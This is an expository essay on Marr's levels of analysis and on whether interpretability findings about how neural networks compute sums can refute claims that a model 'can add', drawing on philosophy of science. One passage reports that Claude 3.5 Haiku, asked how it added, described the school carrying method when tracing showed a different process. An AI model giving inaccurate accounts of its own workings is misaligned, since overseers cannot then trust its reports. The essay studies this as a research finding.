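# Marr's levels and whether findings about mechanism can refute claims about AI capabilities

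## Marr's three levels and capability claims about neural networks

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of describing a system that processes information: what the system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, drew the distinction for both brains and machines. It bears on a question about artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose people say that a network can add because it correctly answers nearly every addition problem they give it. Researchers then look inside and find a procedure very different from the one children learn at school. Was it wrong to say that the network can add?

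In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported a similar case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, gets from 36 + 59 to 95. One path through the network produced a rough total near 92, and another used only the last digits to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, although the tracing showed the same two paths at work. Anthropic still wrote in its summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), that Claude can add numbers correctly "in its head". Some readers will find that description natural, while others will feel that merging a rough estimate with a last digit is something other than adding.

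### The cash register

Marr explained his levels with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the opening chapter of his book *Vision*. The register does arithmetic, so the first thing to understand is addition. Addition maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. The order and grouping of the numbers make no difference to the result, and adding zero changes nothing. These properties hold in Arabic, Roman or binary notation, and for any method of adding. Marr placed this kind of description at the computational level, along with the reason a register should add prices rather than, say, multiply them.

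The algorithmic level describes how a register carries out the mapping. Its designer has to choose a representation, which is a system of symbols for the numbers, and an algorithm, which is a step-by-step procedure for turning the input symbols into the output symbols. Most registers use Arabic numerals and the column method. The machine adds the rightmost digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries 1 into the next column if the result exceeds 9, and repeats this towards the left. The two choices depend on each other. The column method works because each place in an Arabic numeral stands for a power of ten, and Roman numerals have no such places. Several algorithms may work with the same representation, and Marr pointed out that one may be faster while another copes better with small errors in its data.

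The implementation level concerns the physical parts. An old register with gears, a newer one with transistors and a child with a pencil may all use the column method. Marr also gave the example of a computer that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. It played noughts and crosses using the standard algorithm that never loses.

Marr held that the levels are "coupled, but only loosely". The task and the hardware both influence which algorithm a designer picks, and some algorithms suit some hardware badly. But there is a wide choice at each level, and explaining a system at one level raises questions that are fairly independent of the other two. A few years earlier, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) had put this a little more strongly, calling the levels "nearly independent". It counted four levels, with a separate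 one for mechanisms such as adders and memories.

In his research on vision, for example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the left eye's image to the right eye's. Experiments on what people see then persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and they proposed another. Their theory of what the process computes stayed the same. Marr observed in the 1982 chapter that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or lack information they need, which is why behaviour can be evidence about the algorithm that produces it.

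### One function, several procedures

The loose coupling has a simple mathematical side. In mathematics a function pairs each input with one output, and its extension is the full set of those pairs. For addition on the whole numbers the extension is

{((a, b), c) : a and b are whole numbers and c = a + b}.

The set contains ((3, 4), 7), ((36, 59), 95) and infinitely many other members, but nothing about how anyone gets from 36 and 59 to 95. In *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, the psychologists Cooper and Peebles (2015) suggest that a function, understood as such a set, can answer the question of what a device does. They recommend treating why it does so as a separate question where possible.

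Two procedures share an extension when they give the same output for every input. The whole numbers from 0 to 99 form 10,000 ordered pairs, and the column method can add any of them. For 36 + 59, it adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. An idealised version of what the Anthropic team found in Haiku has two parts. One always narrows the total to a run of ten consecutive whole numbers, here 88 to 97. The other looks up the last digit in a memorised table of one-digit sums and finds 5. Any run of ten consecutive whole numbers contains exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

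If the first part always puts the total in the right run, this procedure gives the correct answer for all 10,000 pairs, so it has the same extension as the column method over that range. The two couldn't be distinguished by their answers alone, though they might be by timing them or examining their internal workings. If the first part occasionally puts the total in the wrong run, the last digit is still right but the answer is off by a multiple of ten. The extensions then differ, even if only for a few of the 10,000 pairs.

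Marr's example in the 1976 paper was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. A digital computer does this in serial steps using the fast Fourier transform, while a laser with photographic plates does it optically, all at once. Marr regarded these as different algorithms for the same computation and thought the choice between them should depend on the available equipment.

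### How a transformer produces a sum

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. Depending on the model, a number such as 4,817 may be one token or several. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between token positions, and a block of artificial neurons called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information within each position. The network's parameters, or weights, determine what the layers do. Training adjusts these numbers, and large models have billions of them. The usual training task is to predict the next token of a text from the ones before it.

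Attention on its own treats a text as an unordered collection of tokens. Designers therefore add a position encoding, a numerical signal of where each token is in the text. Addition depends heavily on this signal, because the model has to match the tens digit of one number with the tens digit of the other. The context window limits how many tokens the model can take into account at once.

The network generates text one token at a time. It scores every possible next token, the surrounding program picks one and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. In ordinary notation, the digits of a sum therefore appear from left to right, whereas the column method works from right to left. This makes carrying awkward, because a change in the last column can alter the first digit. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1,000. The network has to work out any carry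 that affects the first digit before writing that digit, with a fixed number of layers.

A model can get around this by writing out intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input for what follows, so the model can do more computation and store partial results. Anthropic found the two paths in Haiku when the model answered without a chain of thought.

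### Capability claims and mechanistic findings

A capability claim, such as "this model can add", is a statement that a system can do a kind of task. AI researchers mostly base such claims on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The score is usually the proportion of tasks the system gets right. A capability claim is broader than a score because the benchmark contains only some instances of the kind of task the claim covers.

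A public contest run by the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos illustrates the step from test results to a claim about capability. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. An entry qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random problems right; the checking program also tries ten edge cases, including the longest possible chains of carries. Each number can run from 0 to 9,999,999,999, so there are 10²⁰ possible problems, and the random test samples one in every 10¹⁶. Few people would hesitate to say that an entry with a perfect score can add ten-digit numbers.

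The contest also shows how little one can infer about a network's mechanism from its score. The rules forbid any code specific to addition outside the network but leave contestants much freedom within it. Some train their networks on examples and others set every weight by hand. The smallest trained entry has 62 parameters and the smallest hand-made one has 10, and both score 100%. The 10-parameter network has a single layer and a rotary position encoding, which rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that grows with its position, so that attention can find the digits that belong together. Another hand-made network, with 36 parameters and two layers, also scores 100% but uses an encoding that weakens attention with distance. Its designer set the weakening to a factor of ten for each step, so that digits count in proportion to their place value.

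A mechanistic finding is a result about the internal representations, procedures or components that produce a system's outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such results in neural networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that it is needed because engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. For example, nobody programmed the two addition paths into Haiku, so researchers had to discover them. Researchers most often look for circuits. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) defines a circuit as a small set of interacting components that together carry out a specific function. Researchers have found unexpected circuits in small networks too. Before the Haiku study, Quirke and Barez (2024) reported in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* that a one-layer transformer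 that adds numbers processes digits in separate streams and uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer.

A component can be active during addition without helping to produce the answer, so researchers test its role by changing its activity and watching the output. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a component that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. It was active well beyond arithmetic exercises, for instance when Haiku had to supply the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960. Haiku answered 1995. When the team replaced the component with the one for 9 plus 9, the answer changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. However, the team reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases their tools recovered a small fraction of what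 the network does.

Mechanistic findings fall below Marr's top level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models, and classes the study of neurons and circuits under implementation and the study of representations and processes under the algorithmic level. The paper adds that neural networks blur the line between these two levels, but that matters little here, because a discovery like the one in Haiku concerns how the network gets its totals under either classification. It is harder to say what belongs at the top level. The paper starts there from what training optimises, which for a language model is the prediction of text, while "this model can add" picks out a much narrower function. The paper also uses a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, the behaviour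 that a tester observes. A model may fail a question because of its wording and still have the ability, so some wrong answers don't necessarily refute a capability claim.

The immunity thesis holds that no finding about algorithm or implementation can refute a capability claim. "This network can add" states which function the network computes, and many procedures compute that function, so learning which one the network uses cannot make the claim false. The opposing view is that some such findings can refute a capability claim, because the claim also covers problems nobody has yet given the network, including longer ones, and the procedure inside determines what the network will do with them. Someone who holds this view can still accept that Haiku adds, since an unfamiliar procedure may be a good way of adding.

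## What a computational-level description specifies

The immunity thesis treats "this network can add" as a description at Marr's computational level. Whether a finding about mechanism could refute such a description depends on what the description contains, and Marr never defined that in general terms. Shagrir and Bechtel note in *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* (2014) that he worked out theories of particular visual tasks and left philosophers to extract the general idea. Philosophers have interpreted it in at least four ways.

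### A filter in the retina

Marr's theory of the retina is a good place to compare them. Light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye register the brightness at each point of the image. Marr argued that cells further along, the ganglion cells, then in effect compute

∇²G ∗ I

Here I is the array of brightness values. G is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights, and the star is convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Convolving with G alone would blur the image. The Laplacian, ∇², adds the horizontal and vertical second derivatives, so it measures how quickly the slope of the brightness is changing.

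A single row of pixels, without the blurring, shows what this achieves. The second derivative at a pixel is roughly the sum of its two neighbours minus twice its own value. In a row with the values 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the four inner pixels give 0, 40, −40, 0, and the sign flips exactly where the brightness jumps. Vision researchers call this flip a zero-crossing. A row that brightens steadily, such as 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, gives 0 at every inner pixel. The filter therefore removes gradual shading and picks out sharp changes, which often come from the boundaries of objects.

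Marr called the formula a precise specification of what the retina does "from a computational point of view". Philosophers disagree about whether such a specification is the whole of the computational level, or even the main part of it.

### What the signals stand for

Most commentators describe the task by what its inputs and outputs represent. In early vision, the inputs represent light intensities and the outputs represent edges, and in a cash register, the inputs represent prices and the output represents their total. Shagrir and Bechtel call this the standard interpretation. Its supporters usually treat such a description as what needs to be explained, and expect the explanation to come from the algorithmic level.

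Findings from inside a system can bear on a computational-level description, because somebody has to discover what the system's signals represent. *The Philosophy and the Approach* quotes an example from the physiologist Horace Barlow. He found that one type of ganglion cell in the frog's retina responds most strongly to something like a small black disc moving to and fro. Intact frogs that see such a disc often turn towards it and snap. Barlow concluded that the cells were "bug detectors". If they had responded just as strongly to any change in brightness, he would have needed another description.

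There is less to discover about a chatbot, at least about what its inputs and outputs represent. They are written numerals, which people already use to stand for numbers.

Shagrir and Bechtel agree that scientists need such descriptions, but they doubt that providing them was the main purpose of Marr's top level. Neuroscientists had already learned from single-cell recordings that cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to oriented lines. If a computational theory only restated such results, Marr would have added little.

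### The function on its own

The philosopher Frances Egan holds that the top level specifies only a mathematical function. On her view, the formula for the retina places the filter in a well-understood class of mathematical devices, and the theory would be the same if the numbers were not light intensities. She calls what the signals represent a "gloss" that helps people connect the mathematics with seeing. *A Clearer Vision*, a reply to Egan, objects that she reaches this view by giving computational psychology the goals of its algorithmic level, and that representation has a real explanatory role at the top level.

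An advantage of Egan's account is its exact condition for adding, which she gives in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017). A physical system computes addition if its physical states can be mapped to numbers such that whenever the system goes into the state that maps to n, and then into the state that maps to m, this causes it to go into the state that maps to n + m. The condition doesn't restrict what happens in between, so gears, transistors and the two paths in Haiku can all meet it.

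Of the four accounts, this one is the most favourable to the immunity thesis, but the protection extends only to the intermediate steps. The word "whenever" covers pairs of numbers that nobody has tried, and the link between the starting states and the final state is causal. Egan herself counts it as a strength that a function specified by a rule predicts outputs well beyond the observed data. Those predictions can be false, and inspecting the mechanism can show that they are. Suppose an engineer opens a mechanical register and finds that it has four number wheels, with nothing to receive a carry from the leftmost one. She can tell without pressing a key that 9,999 + 1 will come out as 0000. Her finding about the gears shows that the register doesn't compute addition for all whole numbers. People might still reasonably say that the register adds, but they would need to say over what range.

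### A sketch with the parts left out

In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue that analyses of psychological capacities are sketches of mechanisms. A sketch leaves out some of the mechanism's structure, and it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once scientists fill in the gaps. They apply this to both Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. The formula for the retina would then be a placeholder for an account of the receptors, the ganglion cells and their connections.

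A sketch limits what the parts could be, and scientists may have to revise it when they find the actual parts. If ganglion cells could not compare a point with its surroundings, they could not compute anything like a second derivative, and scientists would have to abandon the formula. Mechanistic findings therefore bear most directly here, which is one reason Piccinini and Craver deny that psychology is autonomous from neuroscience.

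Shagrir and Bechtel think this misplaces the top level. In Marr's scheme, the algorithm and the hardware belong together because both concern the inside of the system, while the computational level describes the task and the surroundings. The philosopher Carlos Zednik keeps the mechanistic outlook without merging the levels. In *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, he treats the top level as a description of a mechanism's behaviour and its environment, and discusses sketches under the algorithmic level. He also points out that a sketch may be incomplete, but what it includes must be correct.

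If "Haiku adds" is a sketch that leaves the method unspecified, the discovery of two parallel paths supplies the method. The discovery would count against the claim only if the claim already said that Haiku carries the 1.

### Why addition and not multiplication

For Marr, what a device computes was only half of the top level, and the other half was why. He justified the cash register's use of addition by four rules that shoppers take for granted:

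1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with an item costs the same as the item alone.
2. The order in which goods reach the cashier doesn't affect the total.
3. Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't affect the total.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the customer having spent nothing.

Multiplication breaks the rule about zero, because 0 × 5 is 0 and the item would be free. The four rules don't quite define addition, though Marr wrote that they do as a matter of mathematical theorem. They are the axioms of an abelian group, and many operations satisfy them. For example, a register that counts up to 99 and then starts again from 0 would total items at 60 and 50 pence as 10 pence. Order and grouping don't affect its totals, buying nothing changes nothing, and refunds cancel purchases. It therefore obeys all four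 rules, but it undercharges anyone who spends a pound or more.

For prices in whole pence, the argument works if we add the rule that a one-penny item always raises the total by exactly one penny. A purchase of 50 pence then costs the same as fifty one-penny items, and the third rule lets the cashier ring these up one at a time. Each raises the total by a penny, so 60 and 50 must come to 110. The rules of shopping therefore do determine that addition is the right operation, but they must include one that Marr left out.

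*Marr on computational-level theories* (Shagrir 2010) gave this second half of the top level its own role in explanation, and Shagrir and Bechtel build their account on it. For them, a computational-level description combines a function with the facts about the surroundings that make it the right one. The retina computes second derivatives, rather than factorisations or exponentials, because in our surroundings the light reaching the eye tends to change sharply along the edges of things. The theory of matching the two eyes' images, which Marr kept when he changed the algorithm, also relies on facts about the surroundings. It requires that a dot in one image match at most one dot in the other, because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and that depth vary smoothly almost everywhere, because most surfaces are smooth. In a world of spiky objects, the brain could carry out the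 same computation but would no longer find the right matches.

Egan's view is closer to Shagrir and Bechtel's than the debate sometimes suggests. In her 2017 paper, she grants that computing the formula would help an organism see only in some environments, and that an explanation of seeing has to include such facts about the environment. She treats these facts as a supplement to the mathematical description, whereas Shagrir and Bechtel make them part of what the top level provides.

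A system's surroundings also help researchers find out which function it computes. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) describe a case in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*. Recordings showed that a group of brainstem cells receives signals about the eye's velocity and sends out signals about its position. Position is the integral of velocity over time, so theorists quickly inferred that the cells integrate. Bechtel and Shagrir add that Marr was too optimistic in thinking such clues are always easy to see.

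When the clues to a system's task are poor, research on its mechanism can change the computational-level description. Shagrir and Bechtel hold that a task is conceptually independent of any mechanism, so finding edges would remain a task for a visual system even if human brains failed at it. But they think scientists often revise their view of which task a given system performs as they learn how it works. For example, after researchers found that visual processing splits into two pathways, they began to distinguish two components of vision. Such a finding gives evidence about which task the system performs but does not change the mathematics of each task.

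### Predicting text or doing the sum

For a language model, the function at the computational level could be next-token prediction or the task the prompt sets. Ku and colleagues start from prediction because people defined that training task and understand it well. They compare it to the evolutionary pressures that shape organisms. Knowing the pressure lets a scientist predict features of the result, and here the prediction is that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency should not matter.

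Ku and colleagues support this with results that R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues published in 2024 on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. When it decoded messages in a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely strings of words. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these figures shouldn't be treated as measurements of current ones. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) still report that the statistics of the training data can interfere with systematic reasoning in language models. They add that people's expectations can interfere with their reasoning too.

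A small calculation with invented figures shows how training on prediction could produce such errors. Suppose that a network's imperfect processing of the list favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 1, but 30 is ten times as common as 29 in text like this. By Bayes' rule the two ratios multiply, giving odds of 3 to 10 for 29, so 30 is the better guess. If the processing instead favoured 29 by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 100 to 1 for 29. The greater frequency of 30 therefore causes an error only when the network's counting is unreliable. An ideal predictor that processed the list exactly would answer 29, provided that the text it was predicting contained correct counts.

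A network can therefore predict text and count letters at the same time, because predicting well requires the count when a text is about to give a correct one. But the function that training rewards can differ from the one that the finished network computes. Bechtel and Shagrir draw a similar line between Marr, who wanted the function that a system really computes, if in idealised form, and researchers who use Bayesian models to work out what it should compute and assume that it comes close. The training task belongs with the second approach. Findings about mechanism can't refute the claim that developers trained a network to predict text, but that claim doesn't help defend a capability claim. It would be just as true of a network that got every sum wrong, so "This model can add" has to be about the task in the prompt.

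That task also has a "why". Griffiths and colleagues argue that rule-governed systems, such as logic and grammar, describe the problem at the computational level because such systems generated much of the data that networks learn from. They assign the network's own processes to the algorithmic level. Arithmetic fits this pattern because people and calculators that could add produced most of the sums in the training text, so a network must get them right to predict them well. But this argument is weaker than the one about shopping. A shop needs correct totals for every basket, while a network that fails on thirty-digit sums is barely penalized in training if such sums hardly ever appear. Text prediction is also no longer the only training task, since developers now train models to follow instructions and reason step by step.

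### Problems without a clean theory

All four accounts assume that the top level has a compact description. Marr had doubts about that. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he distinguished two kinds of theory. A problem has a Type 1 theory if one can state what is to be computed and why, and then look separately for algorithms. The Fourier transform is an example. Other problems have only a Type 2 theory, because many processes solve them by acting simultaneously and their interaction is "its own simplest description". Marr's candidate was protein folding. Many forces act on the chain of amino acids, and only a few matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. Nearly all of the forces matter at some point, so any theory that leaves some out will go wrong. He regarded the two types as ends of a spectrum.

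Marr also warned that researchers can never be quite sure which type they are dealing with, because a clean theory may exist even if they fail to find it. A large program that works without a theory can hide the crucial decisions among the many small ones that any program needs.

A clean theory can also be only an approximation. Marr's example was Bela Julesz's proposal that people can distinguish two visual textures only if certain simple statistics of their brightness differ. The proposal fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in those statistics and still look the same. Marr thought the real explanation was a messy set of grouping processes, which could be quite different in nature from a theory that usually predicted the right result. He suspected the same of English grammar, even though Noam Chomsky's theory of syntax was exactly what he meant by a computational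 theory.

Addition has a Type 1 theory, but a system that produces sums may not. "It adds" might summarise most of a network's outputs well, as Julesz's theory did for texture vision, while a full account would have to list the interacting processes behind them. This would be a real possibility for language models if, as some researchers think, they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Several processes can still add exactly, as in the idealised version of Haiku's procedure, which has two parts and is exact throughout its range. The description "it adds" is exact only if the processes together yield the sum for every pair in the range of the claim. If researchers worked through the processes and found that they sometimes fail to, they would have learned from the mechanism that the description was an approximation.

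In the same paper, Marr wrote that when people do mental arithmetic, they are "doing something well, but it is not arithmetic". He gave no argument for this, since his point was that researchers should begin with things people do fluently, such as seeing. If he meant that people reach correct answers by something other than arithmetic, he was rejecting the immunity thesis for his own favourite kind of example. But he had just listed mental arithmetic among the things people do poorly, so he may only have meant that they make too many mistakes, which a defender of the thesis could accept.

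## The argument for immunity and the autonomy of higher-level sciences

The case for the immunity thesis takes four steps:

1. A capability term, such as "add", names a function and nothing more.
2. If one algorithm computes a function, so do many others, and many physical systems can run any given algorithm.
3. Mechanistic findings concern only the algorithm or the parts that run it.
4. So no mechanistic finding can refute a capability claim.

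By this argument, the two parallel paths in Haiku are no reason to deny that it adds.

Step 1 is open to dispute, because "can add" may also imply something about method or understanding. Suppose for now that it is true.

The part of step 2 about algorithms is easy to prove. If the machine uses the column method, then adds 1 to the total and subtracts it, it is running a different algorithm with the same extension. It could add and subtract 2, 3, or any other whole number instead, so there is no limit to the number of such algorithms. Over a small range, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 99, a printed table of 10,000 answers would also work. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability when many different mechanisms can produce the same function or kind.

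Step 3 looks like a matter of definition. If a capability claim mentions no representations, procedures or components, a mechanistic finding can seem unable to contradict it.

### Refuting a claim and making it less likely

The conclusion is about strict refutation, in which a finding refutes a claim if the two cannot both be true. Evidence can also count against a claim more weakly by making it less probable, which philosophers call disconfirmation.

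Suppose that researchers are 80% confident that a network can add any two ten-digit numbers. They look inside and find that it handles carries in a way they have seen in other networks. Among the networks they have studied, this method appears in 10% of those that add correctly and 60% of those that don't. (The figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, they multiply their initial odds of 4 to 1 by 10/60, which gives 2 to 3, so their confidence falls to 40%. They haven't refuted the claim, and a long series of correct answers could restore their confidence.

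Defenders of the immunity thesis can accept all of this, because they deny only that mechanistic findings can refute capability claims. But the concession is awkward for them. The discovery lowers the odds because networks that handle carries in this way fail more often, so the mechanism must be somehow connected to which function a network computes. With a fuller description of the mechanism, the 10% might fall to zero, because no network that worked in exactly that way could add correctly. The discovery would then refute the claim. The two cases differ in how much the researchers know about the mechanism.

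Strict refutation is a demanding standard for behavioural evidence too. Even a wrong total doesn't always refute the claim that someone can add, because people who can add sometimes make mistakes.

### Pegs, money and molecules

Much of the argument's appeal comes from an older debate in the philosophy of science about explanatory autonomy, the independence of a higher-level explanation from lower-level details. In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave one of the debate's best-known examples, a board with a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one.

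Geometry explains why the peg fits only the square hole. The peg is narrower than that hole, but its face measures about 1.3 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round one. In principle, a physicist could instead calculate the paths of all the atoms in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this would be a worse explanation, if it was one at all, because it would hide the few relevant facts among a huge number of irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation works for any rigid peg and board, whatever they are made of.

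Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, applied similar reasoning to whole sciences. In *Special Sciences* (1974), he argued against the view that every science other than physics must in the end reduce to physics. A law of economics, for example, links one kind of economic situation to another. Reducing it to physics would require laws that match each of these economic kinds to a kind of physical situation, and a law of physics that links the physical kinds in the same way.

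Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If silver coins and debased coins have the same face value, people spend the debased ones and keep the silver. The law is about monetary exchanges, which have very little in common physically. Some involve strings of wampum (shell beads), and others involve dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of alternatives joined by "or". To support a law, the list would also have to include every form of money people could use. Fodor thought it extremely unlikely that such a list would pick out a kind that physics recognises.

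Fodor still held that each exchange is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. He called this token physicalism, and distinguished it from the stronger claim that every kind in every science is a physical kind. He expected psychology to resemble economics because nervous systems may reach the same psychological end by many neural means. He also cited Putnam's point that people could build equivalent automata out of practically anything. But he said these reasons were not conclusive, because whether the kinds of one science match those of another is an empirical question.

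James Woodward, a philosopher of science, offers a more exact way to think about autonomy. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, treats conditional irrelevance as central to how far upper-level explanations can be autonomous. Lower-level details are conditionally irrelevant if, once the higher-level variables are fixed, further variation in the details makes no difference to what one wants to explain. One can write this as

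P(E | do(X = x, Y = y)) = P(E | do(X = x))

Here E is the outcome, X is the set of higher-level variables, Y is the set of lower-level variables, and "do" means that an experimenter sets the values. The equation must hold for every y that is compatible with x.

A standard example is a dilute gas, whose pressure is fixed by its volume, its temperature and the number of molecules. Countless arrangements of molecules are compatible with the same three values, and nearly all of them produce the same pressure. The molecules' motion determines the temperature, but someone who already knows the three values learns almost nothing more about the pressure by tracking individual molecules.

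Whether mechanism matters also depends on what one wants to explain. Anyone who knows that two machines add can predict, without knowing how they work, that both will turn 36 and 59 into 95. To predict which will finish first, one has to know something about their algorithms or parts.

### What jade has to do with adding

Multiple realizability can also count against higher-level sciences. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that if very different physical things fall under one functional kind, scientists can't safely generalise about that kind. Rumana (2025) summarises Kim's best-known example in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both are tough and scatter similar bands of green light, but they have different causal powers, so tests on jadeite alone are a poor guide to nephrite. Kim thought that a psychological kind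 with many different physical realizers would have the same weakness.

The class of things that can add may well be like jade. A working pocket calculator that gets two-digit sums right will also get six-digit sums right, but a child who gets two-digit sums right may make mistakes with longer numbers. Someone who knows only that a system adds short numbers correctly can't tell whether it will also add long ones correctly.

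The problem could even arise within a single system. The one-layer transformer that Quirke and Barez studied uses different algorithms for different digits of the answer, and another network might use one mechanism for short sums and a different one for long sums. Its success with short sums would then be weak evidence about long ones, just as tests on jadeite are weak evidence about nephrite. Researchers would have to examine the network's mechanisms to find out how far the test results generalize. Kim's argument therefore makes mechanistic findings relevant to assessing capability claims, even if "add" names only a function.

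Fodor did not accept Kim's objections, and *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer 2009) takes its title from a question he asked while answering them. Fodor's 1974 paper already contained the basis of a reply. He held there that a generalization can be true and well confirmed even if the events it covers have nothing physical in common. If Gresham's law has held for shells, coins and paper, economists have some reason to expect it to hold for a new currency. Rumana also allows, against Kim, that functional patterns can be stable across different physical realizers, at least when scientists are explaining general types of behaviour.

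The reply is right about some properties of addition. Any system that adds will give the same total for 36 + 59 as for 59 + 36, whatever it is made of. But this follows from the definition of addition, so it is useful only to someone who already knows that the system adds. A tester can't use the definition to determine whether correct answers to short sums are good evidence that the system will answer long ones correctly.

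### Is an explanation without parts incomplete?

Piccinini and Craver make a different argument against autonomy. They focus mainly on functional analysis, which explains a complex capacity by dividing it into simpler ones. For example, a psychologist might divide the capacity to follow a recipe into simpler capacities, such as reading and recognising the ingredients. Piccinini and Craver regard functional analyses as mechanism sketches, which are incomplete mechanistic explanations. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* sets out how this view leads to the conclusion that psychology is not distinct from neuroscience. Psychological explanations are functional analyses, so on this view they are mechanistic too.

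Piccinini and Craver worry that without information about parts, nobody could distinguish the real steps in a process from "arbitrary partitions of the system's capacities". For example, an analyst who saw only Haiku's answers might divide its adding into the steps of the school method, as Haiku's own account did, but the tracing showed a different process. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, would call the analyst's account a how-possibly model, because it describes a mechanism that could produce the result, whereas a how-actually model describes the one that does. Researchers have to test a how-possibly model to establish that it is a how-actually one, because adding detail isn't enough.

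The Erkenntnis paper on the distinctness question is sympathetic to the idea that functional analyses are mechanism sketches but finds the argument for it faulty. Piccinini and Craver give reasons why psychologists should support their theories with evidence about mechanisms, but advice about good practice can't establish their premise about what functional analyses already are. The paper also excludes task analyses, such as an analysis of following a recipe, because these ascribe the simpler capacities to the whole person, while a mechanistic explanation ascribes activities to the parts.

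A reader made a related point in a comment on *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, the blog post announcing Piccinini and Craver's paper. The reader cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on cryptarithmetic, puzzles in which letters stand for the digits of a sum. By the reader's account, their model predicted with about 90% accuracy how people would tackle the puzzles. That accuracy is hard to dismiss as an accident, even though the model left out neurons.

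The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf gives a much fuller reply in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, which discusses models that explain behaviour in terms of representations, processes and resources such as memory stores. One of them, Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, includes a phonological loop, which holds a short series of sounds and refreshes it by silent rehearsal. Experimenters can interfere with the loop in several ways. People find "man, cat, map, cab, can" harder to recall than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen" because the words in the first list sound alike. Words with similar meanings don't cause this trouble. Recall also drops sharply if people have to keep repeating another word while they listen. Hearing speech in a language they don't know interferes with their memory even for digits they have only seen.

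Weiskopf takes such results as evidence that the loop is a real part of the mind's causal organisation, and researchers got them without knowing where in the brain the loop is or how neurons produce it. A psychologist can improve the model by specifying, for example, what code the loop uses. How the brain implements the loop is a new question about a new phenomenon, and the model can explain the memory results before anyone answers it, just as we can explain a broken window by the stone that hit it without tracing the stone's whole history. Weiskopf adds that if an explanation were incomplete until all its parts had been explained, neuroscience would be incomplete too, since neurons are made of further mechanisms.

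This is a good defence of psychology, but it doesn't help the immunity thesis much. Weiskopf says explicitly that any kind of evidence, including neurophysiological evidence, can confirm or disconfirm a cognitive model. Piccinini and Craver had argued that mechanistic details are crucial for telling correct functional explanations from incorrect ones. Weiskopf answers that whether an explanation is autonomous is a separate question from how scientists confirm it. On his view, findings from neuroscience can show that an autonomous explanation is false.

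Weiskopf's defence also protects a different boundary from the one the immunity thesis needs. He separates cognitive models from the implementation level. These models describe representations and processes, so in Marr's scheme they belong mostly to the algorithmic level. The immunity thesis needs a separation one level higher, between the function and the algorithm. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped one of Haiku's addition components for another, they were testing how Haiku represents and combines digits. Much as in the memory experiments, they changed one element and looked for a specific effect on behaviour. A defender of autonomy in Weiskopf's sense can welcome such a result as evidence for a model of Haiku's procedure, and then ask what the procedure would do with other numbers.

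Piccinini and Craver's conclusion doesn't settle the question against immunity either. They may be right that "Haiku adds" is a poor explanation until someone fills in the steps, but a description can be true without explaining anything. Povich mentions Snell's law, which accurately describes how light bends when it passes from one medium to another, such as from air into water, but doesn't explain why it bends. A capability claim could be a description of this kind, and it would be true or false whether or not it explained anything.

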